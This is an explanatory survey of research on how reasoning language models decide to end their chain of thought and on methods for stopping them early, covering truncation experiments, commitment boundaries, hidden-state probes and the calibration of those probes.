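# How reasoning models decide to stop thinking, and methods for stopping them early

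## How a reasoning model thinks, and how its thinking ends

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a chain of thought before it answers. The chain can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the units of text that models read and write, and the user pays for all of them, including those not shown on screen. The chain's length depends mainly on the model. Many models keep thinking well after they reach the answer they will eventually give. Since late 2024, researchers have studied why models stop thinking when they do, and whether a procedure outside the model could stop them sooner without making the answer worse.

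### One token at a time

A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model reads the user's question and all the text generated so far, then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). The software running the model picks one token and appends it to the text, and the step repeats. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. More often it samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, usually from a shortlist of the most likely ones, so the same question can produce different text on each run.

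A reasoning model's output begins with a reasoning trace enclosed in a pair of tags. The closing tag is the end-of-thinking token, and the response to the user follows it. The model "decides to stop thinking" when the software samples this token instead of another token of reasoning. The same layers that give a probability to "therefore" or "wait" also give one to the closing tag, and no separate module inspects a draft answer and approves it. If the closing tag has a 2% probability at some position, about one in fifty runs that reach that position will end their reasoning there. The model's internal assessment of its answer may still influence that probability, and whether it does is a large part of what researchers want to know.

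Thinking ends only when the model generates a closing tag, so it can fail to end. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two small thinking models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, that on some prompts never produced the tag and kept reasoning until they filled their context window. Without a cap on length, they scored close to zero on benchmarks because they never reached an answer. The larger models of the same families ended their traces far more reliably.

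Software can also insert the closing tag, and the model then writes its response as it would after producing the tag itself. Qwen3's non-thinking mode relies on this. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software starts the model's turn with an empty trace that is already closed, and the model answers directly.

### What training rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an influential way to train such models by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of those that score well. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the simplest version, the score gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to keeping the reasoning between the tags. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm subtracted the group's mean from each score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 attempts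 keep to the format and 8 are correct, each correct attempt gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. A correct attempt of 400 tokens gets the same +1 as a correct attempt of 4,000.

This score does not reward brevity, and the traces grew steadily longer during training, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The only limit on length was 32,768 tokens per attempt. DeepSeek raised it to 65,536 after 8,200 steps, and both accuracy and length jumped then, so where this model stopped depended partly on the token limit used in training.

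Other models learn when to stop from a larger model. Developers often fine-tune a smaller model on traces that a larger one has written, a practice called distillation, and the smaller model learns where to stop along with how to reason. The resulting models can differ widely in how long they think. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen3-8B thinks for 1,459 tokens on average and a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 for only 189. The DeepSeek distillation then works out the solution in its visible response, so reasoning can continue after the trace ends.

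### A trace cut at seven points

In the same study, Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B this problem: the ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162; how old will Allen be in ten years? The ratio has 18 parts, so each part is 9 years, Allen is 99 now, and the answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens before the closing tag and got the answer right.

To see what the model would have answered earlier, the researchers copied the trace up to a given number of tokens, added the closing tag followed by the words "Final answer:", and let the model complete the line by greedy decoding. This produces a provisional answer and leaves the original trace unchanged, so the model can continue from it.

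| Reasoning tokens before the cut | Provisional answer | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | wrong |
| 128 | 99 | wrong |
| 256 | 112 | wrong |
| 384 | 119 | wrong |
| 512 | 109 | correct |
| 768 | 109 | correct |
| 1,024 | 109 | correct |

The first two answers are Allen's present age, which suggests that the model had solved the ratio but left out the ten years. The next two are too high, by 3 and by 10. The correct answer appears by token 512, and Dong and colleagues describe the second half of the trace as confirmation. Each provisional answer took only four or five tokens, so stopping at token 512 would have given the same answer as full reasoning with about half the tokens (517 instead of 1,065, counting the final answer in both).

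The saving is easy to see in a finished table but much harder to achieve while the model is running. At token 512, the answers so far are 99, 99, 112, 119, and 109, and they alone give no reason to trust the fifth more than the fourth. A procedure that waited for two identical answers in a row would have stopped at token 128 and returned 99. Stopping at token 256 would have returned 112, even though full reasoning would have produced the correct answer.

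### Overthinking

Overthinking means continuing to reason after further reasoning has stopped improving the answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced the term to the study of reasoning models in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, which examined some of the first such models. Asked for the sum of 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 901 tokens containing 13 separate solutions. The first reached 5 after 39 tokens, and later ones checked the sum by subtraction, in binary and in Roman numerals.

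The researchers then split the outputs of QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems into successive solutions, each a stretch of text containing an explicit answer. When an output contained the correct answer, the first solution already had it in more than 92% of cases. The researchers also defined an efficiency score as the share of tokens up to the first correct solution, averaged over questions. Questions the model never solved counted as zero. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 52.3% on competition problems and 41.9% on elementary-school problems. Both models wrote more solutions on the easier problems.

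This score depends on an answer key. It counts every token after the first correct solution as wasted, including a check that was sensible for a model without the key. In the remaining cases, somewhat under 8%, a later solution was the first correct one. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the text was unnecessary in hindsight, which sets an upper limit on what a stopping procedure could save without losing correct answers.

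Newer models still think at length on easy questions. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions with a limit of 512 tokens. The model answered 95.5% correctly with thinking switched off, but with thinking switched on it finished within the limit on only 0.7% of the questions. These figures don't show when the model settled on an answer within each trace, but they do show that it would have needed more than 512 tokens to finish on a great many questions it could answer without thinking.

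### Hidden states, probes and the quality of a score

Researchers can examine an unfinished trace through provisional answers or through the model's internal activity. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen3-32B), and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token. Hidden states also contain information that never appears in the text the model generates.

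To extract this information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and returns a score between 0 and 1. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score in that range. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut traces into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another language model grade the answer in each chunk, and trained a probe to predict the grade from the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token. Their probe design could include a small hidden layer, but in many cases the simple weighted sum was enough. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it when producing the end-of-thinking token.

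Such scores are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so about 80% of the answers scored 80% should be right. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. It groups the answers by score, takes the gap in each group between the average score and the share of answers that are right, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a probe scores 100 provisional answers. It gives 60 of them a score of 0.9, and 48 of those are right (0.8). It gives the other 40 a score of 0.3, and 14 of those are right (0.35). The gaps are 0.1 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

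A well-calibrated probe can still fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In this example, 62 of the 100 answers are right, so a probe that gave every answer a score of 0.62 would have a calibration error of zero. ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this ability to distinguish them. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Halving all the scores would ruin the calibration without changing the ROC-AUC, so calibration still matters to anyone who wants to stop the model when its answer is 90% likely to be right.

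### Budgets and effort levels

The practice of cutting or extending a trace from outside goes back to Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*. They fine-tuned an ordinary language model on 1,000 reasoning traces and controlled the length of its thinking with a method they called budget forcing. The software shortens a trace by appending the end-of-thinking token at a set limit, and the model then gives its current best answer. It lengthens a trace by blocking that token and writing "Wait" in its place. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop, but after the inserted "Wait" it rereads the word and finds three.

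Extending the traces in this way raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The gain levelled off by the time the software had blocked the ending six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Muennighoff and colleagues showed, on a very small sample, that a model can stop too early as well as too late.

Qwen3 made shortening the trace a product feature. The user sets a thinking budget in tokens. When the trace reaches it, the software inserts a sentence saying that time is limited and the model must now answer, then closes the trace. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that the Qwen Team never explicitly trained the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, and that this ability was a by-product of training it both with and without thinking. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how thinking affects a model's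 reading of words like "some", cuts traces with Qwen3's sentence and also with only a closing tag, in case mentioning time pressure itself changes the answer.

The large commercial developers have mostly moved from token budgets to effort levels. OpenAI's documentation lists settings from "none" to "max", but each model accepts only some of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none". Anthropic's *Effort* page lists five levels for Claude Fable 5.2 and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Google's Gemini 2.5 models took a token budget, which Google warns they might overshoot or undershoot. Google recommends levels for Gemini 3 and later models.

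An effort level influences how much a model tends to think, but the model still decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* page mentions that the chosen level becomes part of the prompt. The model therefore receives the setting as text, which, like any other text before the trace, can change the probabilities of the tokens that follow, including the one that ends thinking.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer a hard limit on total output. Unlike budget forcing, it stops generation without prompting the model for an answer. OpenAI warns that a request can hit the limit before any visible text appears, in which case the user pays for the reasoning and receives nothing. It advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

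OpenAI does not show users the reasoning tokens of these models, and Anthropic returns at most a summary. Researchers need open weights to cut a trace at token 512, record the token probabilities of a provisional answer, or read a hidden state, so work on early stopping relies largely on model families such as Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 distillations.

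## When the answer settles during a reasoning trace

The provisional answers to the question about Allen's age became correct between token 384 and token 512. Seven cuts are too few to locate the change more precisely, and one trace isn't enough to tell how typical it is. Several groups have therefore cut thousands of traces, often after every sentence.

### Cutting after every sentence

The experiment is older than reasoning models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used it to find out whether a model's written reasoning contributed to its answer. If the answer no longer changes as more of the reasoning is restored, the model probably wrote the rest after the conclusion was already fixed. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied the method to three open-weight reasoning models and also measured how confident each model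 was at every cut. They proceeded as follows:

1. The model writes a complete trace, and the researchers split it into n sentences.
2. They make n + 1 prefixes of the trace: an empty one, the first sentence, the first two sentences, and so on up to the whole trace.
3. After each prefix they close the thinking and request a provisional answer, much as Dong and colleagues did. They record the answer and its confidence pᵢ, the probability of the answer's first token after i sentences of reasoning.
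4. A program compares each provisional answer with the one the model gives after the whole trace, and treats 3/2 and 1.5 as the same answer.

Each answer is compared with the model's own final answer, so a trace can settle on a wrong answer. Comparing only the first token is unreliable when different answers start with the same token. In one Qwen3-14B trace the final answer was 49, but some earlier prefixes led to 420 or 406, so a high probability for the shared first token "4" is weak evidence of which number the model would give. Scalena and colleagues discarded traces with such collisions, which were about 9% of traces on average but 57% of those from Google's gemma-4-26B on AIME 2025.

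The method requires up to n + 1 extra runs of the model per trace. That is feasible in research but takes far too much computation to be a practical way of deciding when to stop.

### Four moments that are easy to confuse

In papers, the point when a model "reaches its answer" may refer to any of four moments. The invented trace below shows how they differ. The correct answer is 12, and the model's final answer is 15.

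| Cut | Provisional answer | Confidence | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.30 | |
| 2 | 12 | 0.40 | first correct answer |
| 3 | 15 | 0.45 | first appearance of the eventual answer |
| 4 | 12 | 0.50 | |
| 5 | 15 | 0.55 | last change of answer |
| 6 | 15 | 0.90 | largest jump in confidence |
| 7 | 15 | 0.95 | |

In the trace about Allen's age, the first three of these moments all fall at token 512. They do not coincide in a trace that Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, recorded from Qwen3-4B on a problem about the angle of a slice in a pie chart. After 1,235 tokens, the provisional answer was 107°, which is correct. It then changed to 106° and went back to 107°, where it stayed from token 1,573 onwards. A procedure that stopped the model while the provisional answer was 106° would have returned the wrong angle.

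Chen and colleagues' efficiency score depends on where the first correct answer appears, and finding that point requires an answer key. You can find where the answer last changes without a key, but only after the trace ends, because until then the answer could change again.

*The First Impression Problem* (2025) treats two of the moments as the same. It looks for the earliest chunk of a trace that contains the model's final answer, and takes that chunk as the place where the model first reaches the correct answer. This holds only if the final answer is correct, and even then the model may have abandoned the answer after that chunk and come back to it. *Know When to Stop* (2026) uses the term "answer drift" for traces that, like the invented trace, reach the correct answer and then end on a wrong one, so they have a first correct answer but the model never settles on it.

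Both papers search for answers that the model wrote in its trace. The model's provisional answer may be correct well before the model writes it down, or may be wrong just after.

### The largest jump in confidence

Scalena and colleagues studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks: MATH-500 (500 competition-style mathematics problems), AIME 2025, ZebraLogic (multi-step logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). They sampled 8 or 16 traces per question, each up to about 16,000 tokens.

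They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence i* with the largest rise in confidence over the sentence before it:

i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Every trace has a largest rise in confidence, even if confidence climbs gradually. To test whether the change was abrupt, Scalena and colleagues compared the largest rise with the second largest. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the median ratio was 4.6 (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9). The researchers also rescaled each trace's confidence so that 0 was its level without any reasoning and 1 its level after the whole trace. On MATH-500, most values for gpt-oss-20b were close to 0 or 1, and a single sentence usually accounted for most of the rise.

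The position of the boundary sentence depended mainly on the model. It came after 13–23% of the trace for gemma-4-26B and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark. After the boundary, confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its starting and final levels in any of the analysed traces.

The main text defines pᵢ as the probability of whichever answer is currently most likely, so the largest jump could be for an answer that the model later drops. An appendix instead uses the probability of the final answer's first token, which would rule this out.

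The reasoning before the boundary was often a real search. Many gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500 went straight from no confident answer to the final one, but a good share passed through at least one "mid-guess", a confident answer that the model later replaced. Traces with mid-guesses were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens against 306). Separate traces of the same problem tended to pass through the same wrong guesses, which suggests that features of the problem lead to them.

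### Damaging the text on either side

Scalena and colleagues then tested whether the answer depends more on the text before the boundary than on the text after it. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, they shifted a randomly chosen share of the numbers up or down by 1 to 5. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary. Then they asked for the answer again.

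| Share of numbers changed | Answer survives damage before the boundary | Answer survives damage after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% of runs | 95% of runs |
| 50% | 27% of runs | 72% of runs |

The gap is large, though the comparison favours the later text. The model still had the intact reasoning behind its answer when the damage came after the boundary, but it had no later text from which to recover when the damage came before.

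Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it, but the bottom row of the table suggests that this is too strong. When half of the later numbers were changed, the model gave a different answer in 28% of runs, so the later text was still affecting the answer. The later reasoning usually doesn't change the answer because the two usually agree.

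In all three models, sentences opening with "wait" or "but" were among the most common signs of doubt both before and after the answer settled. A reader can't tell from such words whether the answer is still open.

### Which traces the boundary describes

Scalena and colleagues excluded traces for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and traces in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. These filters make sense for a study of how reasoning produces an answer, since a trace that adds nothing has no moment at which the answer emerges. But they guarantee that every remaining trace contains a substantial rise in confidence. They also remove easy questions that need no reasoning and hard ones on which the model remains unsure to the end, both of which a stopping procedure would meet in practice.

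In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) kept some easy problems and found a very different pattern. He tested versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model that reasons in its visible response, from three training stages on adding four-digit and six-digit numbers. Among traces that ended correctly, the model could often give the right sum before any reasoning. Accuracy then fell sharply after the first few steps, stayed low or unstable for much of the trace, and recovered near the end.

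Dalton counted a trace as committed once the provisional answer was correct at that point and at every later one. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of traces had committed for any training stage and problem length. At 80% of the way through, the maximum was still only 44.4%.

A model interrupted in the middle of a column-by-column addition can give a partial result, such as the digit it just computed, while the information needed for the full sum is still present inside it. The partial result therefore doesn't show that the model has forgotten the sum. In every truncation experiment, the provisional answer a model gives when forced to answer may differ from the one it would have reached by continuing.

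### Finding the boundary while the model runs

To detect the boundary without repeated interruptions, Scalena and colleagues trained probes to classify each sentence as having no guess, a mid-guess or the final guess. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the sentence and those at the ends of a limited number of earlier sentences. The labels came from the truncation experiment. The researchers trained the probes on half of the MATH-500 traces and used the other three benchmarks to test whether they worked on unfamiliar material. They counted a probe as having fired only after two final-guess predictions in a row, so that a single stray prediction would not trigger it.

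| Model | Benchmark | Fired at or soon after the boundary | Fired too early | Median share of tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 35% |
| | other three | 69–97% | 3–20% | 6–35% |
| gemma-4-26B | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 55% |
| | other three | 98–99% | 0% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 48% |
| | other three | 78–98% | 0–21% | 13–55% |

These savings produce the headline result of traces up to 55% shorter. The 55% reduction was for gemma-4-26B on MATH-500, with a probe that fired too early on 16% of traces and never fired on 25%.

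The effect on accuracy is clearest for gpt-oss-20b, which scored 80% on MATH-500 with full reasoning. Stopping at the first final-guess prediction saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of that accuracy, a loss of about nine percentage points. Waiting for five predictions in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy, a loss of between one and two points. On ZebraLogic, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

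Even so, the probe did better than cutting every trace at the same percentage of its length, which lowered accuracy on MATH-500 to as little as 57%. The probe was therefore using information specific to each trace. Scalena and colleagues didn't compare it with established early-exit methods because they wanted to test whether the boundary can be read from hidden states.

### The last change of answer

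Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, measured when the answer settles, without using confidence. They cut traces from a 32-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 after every sentence and found the earliest point after which the provisional answer never changed. If the answer settles at the seventh of ten sentences, the convergence ratio is 0.7.

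Their main finding is that on mathematics, models typically settle on an answer after about 60% of the steps. The distributions look less favourable to early stopping, since the most common fraction of steps completed when the answer settled was about 0.8 for GSM8K and MATH-500 and about 0.9 for GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 AIME. The fractions clustered near zero only on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that need little reasoning. A typical value of 60% alongside a peak at 80% would mean that a minority of traces settle very early and lower the overall figure.

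Brown and colleagues found that answers settled much earlier on the same MATH-500 problems. They sampled 500 traces from Qwen3-4B and took provisional answers at up to 40 points in each. With a limit of 8,192 tokens per trace, 87.8% of the traces reached a correct answer before the end and kept it at every later point. In half of those, the answer had settled within the first 21% of the trace.

Part of the difference comes from how the two studies count. Liu and Wang counted sentences and included traces that settled on wrong answers, while the 21% refers only to traces that settled on a correct answer before the end. The models' response lengths also differ. On MATH-500, the DeepSeek distillation averaged 1,959 tokens per response, and Qwen3-4B averaged more than twice that. Length matters because the percentage depends on how much a model writes after its answer settles. If two models solve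 a problem in 800 tokens and one checks its work for 200 more while the other checks for 3,200, the first settles at 80% and the second at 20%.

A model that reaches a correct answer may later switch to a wrong one. Among Brown and colleagues' longer traces, which had a limit of 16,384 tokens, 457 had a correct provisional answer at some point, and 121 of those had a wrong one later. Some of the 121 then returned to the correct answer, as the pie-chart trace did.

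Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues found the same instability across five models and eight benchmarks in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). When one stopping method had obtained a correct answer partway through a trace, they checked the answers that other methods obtained later in the same trace. The later answers were wrong in 0.83% of cases for gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2026, and in 20.59% for a distilled 8-billion-parameter model on HaluEval, a test of factual accuracy.

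Because the models sampled these answers at random, some reversals would happen by chance. Nguyen and colleagues therefore picked random stopping points for some of the models and benchmarks, sampled eight answers at each point, and compared the results with the best-fitting curve on which accuracy never falls. The reversals were larger than chance would produce on such a curve, so further reasoning sometimes makes a correct answer less likely.

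### What an average hides

Suppose that the answers to nine out of ten questions settle after 20% of their traces, and the answer to the tenth question settles after 95%. The average is 27.5%. Cutting every trace at half its length saves half of the tokens and is well above that average, but it stops the tenth trace before its answer settles.

*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cuts traces at tokens where the model was especially uncertain what to write next. The most aggressive cut removed 67.4% of the reasoning tokens, and accuracy fell by 8.6%. That drop is an average over all questions. Most questions were unaffected, but the model got some wrong that it had answered correctly with the full trace.

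Brown and colleagues' figures for the longer traces indicate roughly how many questions early stopping puts at risk. Of 500 traces, 438 settled on a correct answer before the end. With perfect hindsight, stopping each of these where it settled and letting the other 62 finish would give 477 correct answers and cut the average trace from 4,809 tokens to 2,065. Of those correct answers, 39 (nearly 8% of all traces) came from traces that had not settled on a correct answer at any earlier sampled point. The median settling point of 20% excludes these traces.

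### Later steps as insurance

A model has to continue or stop before the result of a further check is available. Suppose its first answer is right on 95 questions out of 100, and checking would correct three of the other five. The check leaves the answer unchanged on 97 questions, and a researcher who examines those traces individually will find it redundant in each one. It still raises accuracy by three percentage points, so it can be worth doing on every question if it takes little enough computation.

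The commitment boundary can obscure this because researchers locate it in hindsight. A check that confirms the answer falls after the boundary and looks redundant. If the same kind of check finds an error and leads the model to a new answer, the largest jump in confidence may well come after the check, which then counts as part of the reasoning that produced the answer. Scalena and colleagues caution that steps after the boundary may have uses their method doesn't measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence or supporting a follow-up exchange.

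Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used a language model to find every candidate answer in the traces of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The text after the first candidate made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of the stretches between one candidate and the next repeated the earlier answer, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

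Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, which on average cut token use by 29.9% and accuracy by 3.8 points. On MATH-500, token use fell by 49.4% and accuracy by 3.0 points. On AIME 2025, which is harder, token use fell less (23.2%) and accuracy fell more (5.8 points), because the first candidate came later in the trace and was more often wrong.

In other cases, further reasoning rarely corrects a wrong intermediate answer. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested a system that accepts an intermediate answer and cancels the rest of the reasoning. On 768 questions, it cancelled 369 traces and cut the average time by 34%. It stopped on a wrong answer 25 times, and further reasoning would have corrected only two of those answers.

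## What hidden states reveal about correctness before thinking ends

A provisional answer shows what a model would answer if it stopped now, but not whether that answer is right. Getting one also takes an extra run of the model. A probe avoids this by using hidden states the model computes anyway. Scalena and colleagues' probes classified how far an answer had formed. Other researchers have trained probes to predict whether the answer just reached is correct, or which answer the model will eventually give.

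### "This is correct" and "this will be my answer"

These two targets can lead to different stopping decisions. In the previous section's invented trace, the correct answer was 12, which the model reached at the second cut, but its final answer was 15. An exit rule with a perfect correctness probe would stop at the second cut and return 12. A perfect probe for the final answer would predict 15 from the start, so a rule that relied on it would also return 15. A correctness probe can therefore improve on the full trace's answer, whereas a final-answer probe can at best reproduce it.

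A model's final answer should also be easier to read from its hidden states than whether that answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's decision is produced from its late hidden states, so they must contain it. Correctness also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it at all. In that study, a classifier using hidden states was 7.4 percentage points better than one using only the words of the prompt at predicting whether a model would refuse a question or make something up. For correctness, the gain over the best simple predictor was about 3 points or less, which was within the noise.

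### Training a probe on intermediate answers

Zhang and colleagues used probes to judge whether intermediate answers, which a model writes within its trace, were correct. They studied five distillations of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B, using three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. Each model wrote traces for up to 1,000 questions from each dataset, and a program split the traces into chunks at words such as "wait". Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the correct answer in its prompt, then extracted the intermediate answer from each chunk and marked it right or wrong. Any chunk without an answer was merged into the nearest chunk that had one.

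For the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation, 1,000 MATH questions gave 6,259 chunks with an average length of 615 tokens. The probe turns e, the last-layer hidden state at a chunk's final token, into a probability p that the chunk's answer is correct:

p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are learned numbers, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The linear version has no middle layer and is p = σ(eW + b).

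Most intermediate answers of a strong model are right, so a probe could do well in training by calling every answer correct. Zhang and colleagues countered this by weighting the two classes in the quantity that training minimises:

L = −(1/N) Σ [wα·yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, w is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and α is a setting the researchers tuned. In the MATH data for the Llama distillation, 77% of answers were right, so w is about 0.3. With the chosen α of 2, a right answer counted about 0.6 times as much as a wrong one.

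### How well the scores separate right from wrong

Zhang and colleagues report an ROC-AUC above 0.7 for every model and dataset when training and test questions came from the same source, but their tables include at least one lower value, 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation on KnowLogic. The best result, over 0.9, was for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation on AIME, but that test contained only 104 answers to 25 questions. Expected calibration error was mostly 0.10 or less, but it was 0.13 on the same AIME test and reached 0.14 elsewhere.

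A probe can score well on average and still be little use for deciding when to stop. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B had a calibration error of only 0.03, but at the usual cutoff of 0.5 it classified nearly every answer as correct. On AIME, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation had an accuracy of 85%, but only 37% of the answers it classified as correct were correct. These figures imply that only about 12% of the answers in that test were correct, so a probe that classified every answer as wrong would have been slightly more accurate.

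Zhang and colleagues also tested each probe on the other datasets. These are the results for the same Llama distillation, with calibration error in parentheses:

| Training questions | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

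Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH for this model, though for QwQ-32B a probe trained on MATH scored only 0.55 on GSM8K. Transfer from mathematics to logic was poor. A probe trained on KnowLogic ranked AIME answers well (0.81), but its calibration error there was 0.31. A stopping threshold chosen on one kind of question can therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the probe still ranks the answers well.

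Hidden states contain some information about whether an answer will be correct before the model has written it. Zhang and colleagues trained another probe for the Llama distillation on hidden states from earlier paragraphs of a chunk to predict whether the upcoming answer would be correct. On MATH, its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. Accuracy is a poor measure here because about three-quarters of the answers are right, but ROC-AUC also rose closer to the answer.

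The ability seems stronger in reasoning models. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model that writes short solutions, was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than a probe on the distilled model, and its scores were less well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long traces strengthens self-verification. However, the probe on the ordinary model had only one answer per question to train on, and the two probes scored different solutions.

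### Stopping when the score is high enough

Zhang and colleagues tested the probe as an exit rule on the Llama distillation's finished traces from the MATH test set, which were up to 10,000 tokens long. In each trace, they took the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold and counted the tokens up to that point.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 88.6% | – |
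| 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| 0.85 | 88.2% | about 24% |

The test set has 500 questions, so the loss at a threshold of 0.85 is about two questions. These figures are net, so unchanged accuracy could mean that early exit lost some correct answers and gained as many others. At a threshold of 0.8, the rule scored 87.4%, while stopping every trace after a fixed number of intermediate answers scored about 82.5% with a similar number of tokens.

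The experiment covers one 8-billion-parameter model on one dataset. It also relied on Gemini to find the chunks that contained an answer and extract the answer from each beforehand. A live system would instead have to recognise that an answer has just appeared while the model is still writing, and then get the model to state it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to use it. The savings do show that the model often kept writing after reaching an answer that a probe could identify as very probably right. But the distilled model learned where to stop from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and DeepSeek-R1's training did not reward brevity. The model may well use the information about correctness for something other than stopping.

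### Hard questions or wrong answers

A probe can achieve a high ROC-AUC without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy question and one of ten right on a hard question. A probe that gives every attempt at the easy question 0.9 and every attempt at the hard question 0.1 has a ROC-AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

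AUC(pooled) = λ·AUC(within) + (1 − λ)·AUC(between)

λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. In the example it is 0.18, and the within-question AUC is 0.5, which is chance. If a study uses only one attempt per question, λ is zero, and the pooled figure contains nothing about differences between attempts.

To test how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness, Bulut took 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 attempts and predicted the outcome of each from the model's other attempts at the same problem. This predictor uses neither the problem's text nor the reasoning trace, yet it scored 0.873, in the middle of the 0.79–0.95 range reported for published probes.

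Bulut then reconstructed an earlier result. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) had found that probes could predict success from the first few reasoning tokens, and interpreted this as the model tracking its own progress. He used a public set of MATH problems with 256 attempts each by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation. After four tokens, his probe scored 0.849 across problems but only 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem. The within-problem score stayed at chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512, and the score across problems fell to near chance by token 16. The likely explanation is that the first hidden states still contain information about the question, which fades as the model writes.

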